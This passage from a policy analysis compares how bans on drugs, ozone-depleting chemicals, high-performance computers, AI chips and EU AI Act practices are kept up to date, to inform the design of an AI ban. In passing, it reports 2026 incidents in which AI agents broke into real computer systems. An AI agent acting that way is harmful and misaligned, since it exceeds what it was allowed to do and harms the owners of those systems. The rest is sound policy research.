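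The nitazene ban may have led more producers to sell orphines, but it can't be the reason they began. Brorphine appeared in 2019, and laboratories had found several other orphines by May 2025, before the ban took effect. Switching from nitazenes to orphines did not make the drugs safer, since both are often more potent than fentanyl, according to UNODC's *Emerging threats*. At least 34 nitazenes appeared in 37 countries after 2019.

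**Similarity to a listed drug.** A 1986 US law lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as illegal if it is intended for human consumption and its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a tightly restricted drug. No agency has to list the substance first, so in theory the ban applies to new variants without delay.

In practice, the delay now comes in court, because chemists have no agreed measure of how similar two molecules are. Each side brings its own expert, and the jury decides. A seller may not know until the trial whether a product was legal. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, prosecutors have also had to prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it so. A ban on AI models "substantially similar" to a forbidden one would be at least as hard to apply, because models with nearly the same design can have very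 different abilities, and models with very different designs can have nearly the same abilities.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and simple possession is legal outside prisons. This is the closest drug law comes to a capability definition, because a chemist can't escape the ban by changing a drug's molecule without also removing the effect people buy it for.

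When the Home Office evaluated the Act in 2018, high-street shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly. In the national crime survey, the share of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% in the year after. Use was already falling, though, so the Act may not have caused the whole drop. Street dealers took over much of the trade, homeless people continued to use synthetic cannabinoids heavily, and new substances kept appearing, though more slowly.

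The Act did not end arguments about what it covers either. In 2016, the government's scientific advisers decided that "poppers", a party drug, fell outside it because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The Court of Appeal later ruled that indirect effects count, which put that advice in doubt. Two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 because it is also a medicine, but the same court later rejected that defence.

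Britain has also kept its older drug lists, which carry heavier penalties. It added nitrous oxide to them in 2023 and a broad family of nitazenes in 2025. A government may therefore still need to update its lists even when a blanket ban covers new drugs as soon as they appear.

### Why did the ozone list work better?

One reason for the difference is that CFC customers wanted cold food and light foam, neither of which depended on damaging ozone, so chemists could find other ways to provide them. Drug users want a product to affect the brain, which is the property the law forbids, so a successful substitute tends to bring back the danger.

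AI customers fall somewhere between buyers of ozone-depleting chemicals and buyers of illegal drugs. A hospital that wants better readings of scans doesn't need a general system, and a narrow model could serve it as well as an ozone-safe refrigerator serves a household. But many companies pay for general ability, for example in an agent that can plan a long project and write its own software. For them, a substitute without the feared capabilities may be a worse product.

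Designing a substitute for a banned drug is easier than designing one for a banned refrigerant. A new refrigerant has to be safe, durable and cheap by the tonne, and it may need new equipment, so large companies spent years on testing. Drug sellers skip the safety tests and often don't need to invent anything. Pharmaceutical researchers described the nitazenes, a group of opioids, in the 1950s, so a chemist can look up how to make them even though no company ever sold them.

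When a ban limits training compute, AI developers resemble the drug sellers because they have many cheap ways to stay under the limit, such as reusing an existing model. But developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, and they can't be sure that a new training method works at full scale without paying for a large run, which may waste many millions of dollars if it fails. This makes them more like the refrigerant companies. If the ban is defined by capability instead, a cheap redesign doesn't help developers get around it, whether or not they are at the frontier, provided that the tests can detect the forbidden ability.

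**How many producers are there?** A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs when governments negotiated the treaty, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Officials knew who the producers were, and the companies had a reason to cooperate because they expected to sell the substitutes. Illegal drugs, by contrast, come from an unknown number of laboratories whose owners are already hiding from the police.

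At first sight, AI looks much more like CFCs than illegal drugs. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips made mostly by one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Inspectors could start with a small number of sites. Supporters of a ban could also argue that these companies have far more to lose than a drug laboratory because they have investors, lawyers and expensive buildings.

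There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. First, anybody can copy a model's parameters in hours once they are public, whereas every tonne of CFC-11 has to be made in a factory. The number of possible developers also grows as old capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and the CFC-11 case shows that small producers can replace large ones after a ban. Second, the companies' incentives differ. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, but a company whose business plan depends on superintelligence would have no similar substitute to sell. It might still accept a ban that also stopped its rivals, particularly if it could make money from narrower systems.

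Regular scientific review can't explain the whole difference between the ozone and drug lists, because both have it. The ozone panels report at least every four years, and the drug commission votes every year on the World Health Organization's advice. The more important difference is how much each decision covers. Ozone negotiators knew nearly all the chemicals that mattered and could move up the phase-out of a whole group in a single vote. Drug experts have to assemble evidence on each substance separately while sellers introduce new ones.

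AI has the beginnings of a regular scientific review process. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publishes a regular report on AI safety, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that is meant to report every year. Neither is used to update a ban, because no international ban exists. If one did, reviewing a compute limit every four years would be much too slow, because algorithmic progress could use up even a wide safety margin before the next review.

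A ban on AI systems could be updated faster than the list of ozone-depleting chemicals, because evaluators can test a model in days or weeks, while atmospheric scientists need years of measurements to confirm a trend. But evaluators can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access or the law forces it to, whereas ozone scientists could measure CFCs in the open air without permission from manufacturers such as DuPont.

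## Are adjustable numerical thresholds adjusted in time?

An adjustable threshold should make it easy for a regulator to correct a boundary that turns out to be wrong. Governments have used such thresholds for computing power since the early 1990s, first in American export controls and more recently in the EU's AI Act. The American limits stop companies from selling certain computers and chips abroad without a licence, and the European one gives developers extra duties. Neither bans AI, but officials have had to keep the thresholds up to date with fast-changing technology, as they would under a ban.

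### Computer exports in the 1990s

Commercial high-performance computers can also simulate nuclear weapon tests and run military communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The US government therefore required a licence to export the fastest ones to many countries.

The export rule measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which any exporter could calculate from a data sheet. Officials multiplied each processor's maximum rate by a weight for the length of the numbers, 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96). An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. They then added up the results for all the processors in the machine, with a discount for each one after the first.

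| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers, if lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer for export purposes. The later ones applied to a group of about 50 countries that included Russia and China. Officials raised the limit seven times, six of them in the first ten years. By 2002 it was almost 1,000 times the original figure, which is close to doubling every year.

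After January 1996 the limit stayed the same for three and a half years, then went up five times in 30 months. By the end of the long gap, some desktop computers were fast enough to fall under the controls. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new Power Mac G4, because the controls covered it.

The 1996 change had also removed the licence requirement for most civilian buyers and left exporters to work out whether a customer was military. In 1997, companies shipped several high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military buyer in China without a licence, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that also examined the American fentanyl ban.)

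Congress responded with a law, which took effect in 1998, requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the restricted countries. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Exporters reported 938 proposed sales in the period GAO examined.

The law also slowed changes to this notification level. The president first had to send Congress a report on whether foreign companies sold similar machines, what military uses the machines had and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could take effect only 180 days later, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in 2000. After the increase of July 1999, exporters had to keep reporting sales at the old level until January 2000. The wait didn't apply to the licence limit, and GAO reported that the August 2000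 figure of 28,000 MTOPS took effect immediately.

### Why the increases didn't save the limit

GAO reviewed these decisions for nearly a decade and objected mainly to the government's reasons for them. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that proposed a sensible test. A limit is useful only if it is above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that some important military task requires. If common machines are already fast enough for all the important tasks, no useful limit exists.

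But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence that high-performance computers had become uncontrollable and didn't assess how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) told Congress that the government had still not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) argues that the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS also needed a more thorough analysis. The Bush administration had argued that other countries would sell such machines if American companies didn't. It also expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to go on sale in large numbers in early 2002, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

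Officials could see what companies were about to sell but had never settled how much computing power was dangerous, so they raised the limit to keep up with the market. This kept ordinary products legal, but it was hard to justify because dangerous uses did not need faster machines every year. A nuclear weapon simulation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 needed no more in 2002, when the limit was 19 times that amount.

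The unit was also becoming inadequate, because MTOPS measured a single machine and engineers at NASA and elsewhere had begun linking ordinary computers in the mid-1990s into clusters that could share a large calculation. A buyer could import dozens of machines, each below the limit, and connect them. In December 2000 GAO concluded that this had made the controls ineffective. The Bush administration agreed and cited this as a reason to raise the limit. Lowering it wouldn't have helped much, because the controls would have covered more office computers and buyers could still have linked a larger number of slower ones.

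In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The new unit measures trillions of operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a machine with non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second. GAO found that the president's justification again left out some of what the law required.

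The new unit suited the computers that physicists use for simulations, but it didn't count operations on the shorter numbers that AI developers mostly use. The A100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit ones. The US government therefore needed another measure when it decided to restrict China's access to AI chips.

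### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers processed. The A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100's speed was exactly 600. Fast links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

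A month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it also slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and called that version the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, after its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the slower links.

The rule was easy to design around because it covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could give up whichever feature its customers would miss less and keep the other. A rule that covers chips meeting *either* condition is harder to avoid, but it also covers more harmless products, such as powerful gaming chips with slow links.

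In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links, so any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence. The rule also used performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling several small, powerful chips for customers to join together. Controls on weaker chips began at a score of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a score of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

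Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it was just below both limits.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
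| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 is a poor chip for training, with only about 15% of the H100's processing score. But it can read its memory faster than the H100, and neither rule measured memory speed. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. It became more valuable as developers began to spend more computation on long chains of reasoning. The 2023 rule had fixed the measurement of training performance shortly before a chip's performance at running trained models became much more important.

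In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control it the next day. Reports of the H20 had already appeared in November. The government didn't require a licence for it until April 2025, under a new president, about 17 months after those reports. The correction for the A800 had taken about 11 months.

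The government introduced the H20 requirement in a letter to Nvidia, without first rewriting the general rule. Such letters are useful against a company that designs products to stay under a published threshold, because officials can restrict a product by name. They also make the law less predictable. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders that had been legal a week earlier.

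Three months later the government reversed course and said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips with scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although its score is more than three times the original limit of 4,800. Within three and a half years, the department had used link speed, density and memory speed alongside the processing score.

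The older computer limit had gone out of date mainly because ordinary products became faster until they passed it. The chip limits failed sooner because a company with billions of dollars at stake could design a product to fit them. A published cap on training compute would give AI developers the same opportunity, and they wouldn't need to manufacture anything. A developer could stop a training run at 99% of the limit and then improve the model using methods that don't count toward it.

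### The EU's 10²⁵ line

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold for deciding which general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a scale that affects the whole Union. A model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

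A developer may build and sell a model above the threshold, but must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching it, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

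The Act lets the Commission correct the presumption in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the duties stop if the Commission agrees, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also decide to put an individual model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after a scientific panel of independent experts sends it a "qualified alert" about a model the panel suspects belongs there.

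When making such a decision, officials consider the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because even a modest bias can do systemic harm if enough people rely on the model.

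*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, even though training it took only about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could do so partly because of the specific kind of data the model takes in and produces. No plausible change to the threshold would deal with a model like this well, since lowering it to 10²⁴ FLOP would also cover many ordinary chatbots.

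The counting rules also leave companies some room to stay below the threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. But under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add almost 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly the whole threshold, without taking on those duties.

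### A line that was supposed to move

When legislators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, only one or two models were above it. The legislators expected the threshold to change. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the introduction to the Act, calls it an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time" as methods and hardware improve.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary". The Commission uses delegated acts to change non-essential parts of an EU law, under a power given in that law. It consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new number becomes law. This process is faster than even an uncontested change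 to the chemical weapons Schedules.

The weak part of the duty to adjust the threshold is the phrase "when necessary", because the Commission decides when an adjustment is necessary. The Commission's *General FAQ* says it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary, but another of its documents says it "may" do so to keep singling out the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Commission must consider every year whether to change the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI. The same page says the Commission can adapt the compute threshold, but gives no date by which it must consider doing so.

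Criticism of the compute threshold began before the duties applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* reported that compute was becoming a weaker guide to capability because of more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral were already above the threshold.

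Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July the Commission had a plan to update the threshold and intended to brief member states at a meeting on 18 September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

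In October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also proposed regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Their proposal appeared in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

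In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By 9 April, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to exceed it in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

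Legislators could then have changed the threshold themselves, but they left it as it was. On 29 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted amendments to the AI Act that, among other things, postponed rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026. The Commission began enforcing the duties in August with the original threshold, and in late November its online edition of the Act still gave 10²⁵.

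The update lag is therefore at least 17 months, counting from July 2025, when the Commission was already planning a change. If it adopted a new threshold in December 2026, the normal period for objections would last until March 2027. By then, even a threshold of 10²⁶ might not single out the most advanced models, since Epoch AI forecasts that about 30 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2027.

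### Why the number has stayed the same

The Commission says publicly that its AI Office continuously monitors the technology and that it could change the threshold or add others. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission also wanted to keep this update separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. That could justify waiting a few months for the simplification package to pass, but it is a weaker reason for having made no change six months after the package was adopted, particularly as the Commission can act without new legislation.

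Predictability is a better argument. A company may plan a large training run a year ahead, and it needs to know whether it will have to hire evaluators and improve its security. A threshold that moved at short notice would upset those plans. But this is mainly a reason against lowering the threshold suddenly. If the Commission raises it and removes a company's duties, the company has little reason to complain, apart from the money it has already spent on meeting them. A published schedule of reviews, like the one Erben and colleagues proposed, would give companies more certainty than a duty to update "when necessary".

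Lobbying does not readily explain why the threshold has stayed the same, since the governments known to have pressed the Commission wanted it raised. Lobbying may still have discouraged an increase by making it look like a concession to industry, but there is no direct evidence of this. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), worries about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation more generally.

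It is also hard to agree on what should replace training compute. The AI Office has called compute an "imperfect proxy", and at least one organisation told it in a 2025 consultation that direct capability tests would be better, though it accepted that compute could provide legal certainty for now. Ansari regards Erben and colleagues' framework as the most technically detailed defence of compute thresholds, but it too covers only training and leaves the computation used to run models as an open problem. If the Commission wants to change the metric and the number together, it may be waiting for research that will take years. The Act does not require it to do both at once, so the Commission could raise the number now and add capability tests later.

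The review has most likely been postponed because it has no deadline and the AI Office's small safety unit has had more urgent work. The unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times investigation. In 2026 they had to prepare for enforcement, the Commission's top priority, and then deal with a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents in November. The review is also easier to postpone because a wrong threshold does limited harm, since companies above it can ask for an exemption and the Commission can designate dangerous models below it.

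### Could the line move by itself?

Writing a formula into the law could avoid the delay, because the threshold would change without anyone convening a committee or adopting a delegated act. The Centre for the Governance of AI considered a threshold that covers every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. It forecast that this would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing.

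A formula like this fits the AI Act well because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 can therefore stop qualifying without changing. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the present one. However, regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, and companies often keep that secret.

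The same formula would be a mistake for a ban on dangerous systems. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help somebody build a biological weapon, it remains just as dangerous after another company trains a model ten times as large. A threshold that rose with the largest models would make the first model legal because another company had illegally trained a larger one. The American computer limit failed in the same way.

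The EU's power to designate individual models would be less useful in a ban. Under the current rules, a company that has built a model below 10²⁵ FLOP can start testing and securing it once the Commission designates it, so a late designation still helps. Under a ban on development, designation would come too late, because the company would already have built the dangerous system legally, and somebody might have published or stolen it.

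## Does a scheduled review change what is banned?

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing, but sets no deadline for reconsidering the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The list has changed once, in 2026, when the EU banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The first yearly review came out two weeks after negotiators had agreed on those bans, so the review probably did not cause them.

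### Reviews that report and reviews that decide

Some reviews only require the reviewer to report findings to a legislature, which may act on them or ignore them. Other reviews require somebody with the power to change the rule to decide, by a set date, whether to change it or formally keep it.

American air pollution law works in the second way. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and revise them where appropriate. Citizens can sue if it misses the deadline. The American Lung Association did so over particle pollution, and in 1994 a federal court ordered the agency to finish its review. In 1997 the agency set its first limits on fine particles. The agency can also leave a limit unchanged, as it did for particles in 2020, but it must give reasons, which opponents can challenge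 in court.

Officials nearly always have a reason to put off changing a rule, because a change takes staff time and annoys whoever benefits from the present wording. If nobody has to respond to a report, officials face few consequences for delay. A duty to decide can still produce a bad decision, but it makes somebody responsible for it. Even six-monthly reviews, which the British superintelligence bill would require, can leave a ban out of date if nobody has to act on them.

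### The EU's first yearly review

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and using AI to read the emotions of employees or pupils. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

*Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess the list of banned practices in Article 5 once a year and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The Commission has to propose a change in the law only "if necessary". The same yearly review covers Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can change itself by delegated act. Only the Parliament and the Council can change Article 5, by passing a new law, and almost all new EU laws have to start with a Commission proposal.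 If the Commission finds a gap and proposes nothing, the review has no further effect.

The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and finished on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. Governments can sue the Commission for failing to act, but this is slow. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria for biocides until 2017. A similar case over Article 112 could only have forced the Commission to produce a report.

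The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on three kinds of evidence, including a meeting with member states and a public consultation. When the meeting took place in May 2025, the bans had applied for about three months. Most of the member states present saw no need for changes, mainly because they had no experience of enforcement yet. The consultation that summer brought 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% suggested new bans, but the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

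The third source was a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, mostly taken from news reports. The Commission selected about 30% for closer study, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly 760 incidents, concerned practices that were already banned or might deserve a ban.

Many of them involved AI systems that produced nude or sexual images of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people couldn't apply, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Even so, it described this only as a "potential regulatory gap" that it would analyse further. It proposed no law, and it didn't mention that negotiators had agreed 13 days earlier to close the gap.

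The Commission's main argument for waiting was that it could not evaluate Article 5 properly until the bans had applied for at least a year. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a review of whether the existing bans work, but a much weaker one for delaying a review of what they leave out. An inspector who spends a year looking for illegal social scoring will learn very little about apps that digitally undress people in photographs. Incident data were better evidence of gaps in the bans, but the Commission's data ended in May 2025.

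The Commission also put off some questions it could have settled without new legislation. Most therapy chatbots, for example, fall outside the high-risk list in Annex III, and the Commission decided to keep monitoring them before considering any amendment. The power to change a list is not enough to keep it up to date if the reviewer can always ask for more evidence.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough, but marked the subject for monitoring. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, give the Commission more to consider in its next assessment, due this year. A ban on systems *intended* for malware, however, would probably not have covered those agents, because their developers built them for general use.

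### How the new bans became law

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make nude images of real women and children. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban applications that make such images, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Spanish government says it proposed a ban that month, in La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026).

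Supporters of the ban could use a bill already under negotiation. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal contained no new bans, but the Parliament and the Council could add them as amendments. Supporters therefore didn't have to persuade the Commission to propose a separate law. That would have been difficult because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considered existing laws sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*.

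Governments disagreed about using the bill this way. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their views from late February. Ireland supported adding the bans if they were carefully drafted. Finland opposed adding any prohibited practices because that could delay a law companies needed well before August. Belgium supported the aim but didn't want it to delay the bill, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Spain called its proposal a "red line".

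The August deadline that worried Finland also gave the ban's supporters leverage, because the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 unless the bill passed first. According to *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026), France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill, and the ban was added to the governments' draft position at the last minute. The Council agreed its position on 13 March, and the Parliament's committees backed a similar ban five days later by 101 votes to 9.

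Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July. The new bans have applied since 2 December.

### A boundary that partly updates itself

The new text bans selling, deploying or using a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. In February, France and Spain had suggested wording for systems "intended to" make sexual images, according to Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. A company could have argued that this wording left out a general chatbot such as Grok.

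The final version closes that gap. Under the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, a provider also breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. According to the introduction to the law, in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. When somebody invents a better filter, companies may therefore have to adopt it to comply, without any legislature amending the law. Companies and regulators can still argue about what the state of the art is.

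This approach suits a product ban better than a ban on superintelligence. According to the introduction, companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images. A filter can stop a customer from using that ability, but it gives much less protection against a company losing control of the system during development.

The new boundary also leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are covered. Euronews (2026) reports that users in some countries can no longer generate images of real people in "revealing clothing", but that restriction is separate from the EU's ban, which would not cover many such images.

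### Was it the review or the scandal?

The new bans closed a gap that dated from at least 2019, when users of an app called DeepNude could already turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. The list was therefore incomplete when Article 5 began to apply in February 2025, and the update lag was 22 months. The correction took 321 days from the letter of 15 January 2026. Negotiators reached a deal after 112 days, and the bans applied 209 days later.

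There is some evidence that the yearly review helped. The new law's introduction mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review. In March, the Commission told members of the Parliament that it had examined the question and that the Act did not ban these systems, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, that admission gave the amendment its political impetus.

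The dates don't fit that account very well. Spain had proposed its ban in January, and on 4 February Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that France, Ireland and Slovenia also supported one. The Commission's reply became public in the same week that governments put the ban into their draft. The reply probably helped by making it harder to argue that the law already covered these systems. But the Commission was answering a question that lawmakers had asked because of Grok, and it had not yet published the review.

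The Grok scandal created the demand for a ban, and a quick response was possible because the bill was already being negotiated. In March, Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, described the talks on the bill as the "one opportunity" to ban such apps, The Irish Times reported. The AI Act had taken more than three years from proposal to adoption. If the Grok images had appeared in September 2026, after the bill had passed, supporters of a ban would have needed a new proposal from a Commission that saw little need for one, and the gap in the law would probably still be open.

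Lawmakers can't count on such good timing, and they can't sensibly wait for a scandal before updating a ban on dangerous AI systems, because the event that persuades everybody to correct the ban's boundary might be the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Reviewing the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has had nine review conferences, roughly one every five years. Its core prohibition works like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. States may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production.

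Because the treaty's wording is so broad, the conferences could keep it current by confirming what it covers. In 1986 members agreed that it applied to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. The treaty's main article bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but doesn't mention using them. Iran proposed an amendment to fix this, but the 1996 conference instead declared that use would violate the existing article, so no parliament had to ratify a change.

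The conferences have done much worse when members needed to create something new. The treaty has no inspectors, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. On the last day of that year's review conference, it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and members suspended the meeting for a year. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty but could not agree on a declaration about how its articles were working.

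Conferences decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This does little damage to the scope of the ban, because the existing wording still applies if a conference fails. It would be a serious weakness in a treaty that limits training compute, because if members failed to agree, the old limit would stay in place while algorithmic progress made it less useful.

### Australia changes its cloning ban

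A better example is Australia, where a review led to a change in what was banned. In 2002 its parliament banned human cloning, including both reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a cloned child, and the creation of cloned embryos for research. Scientists hoped to use these embryos as a source of stem cells. The law required an independent review after two years and a report within three. The reviewers had to consider developments in science and medicine as well as community standards.

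A committee of six, led by the former judge John Lockhart, reported on 19 December 2005, exactly three years after the ban became law. Among its 54 recommendations, it said that reproductive cloning should stay illegal, but that scientists should be able to create cloned embryos for research under licence, as long as the embryos did not develop for more than 14 days.

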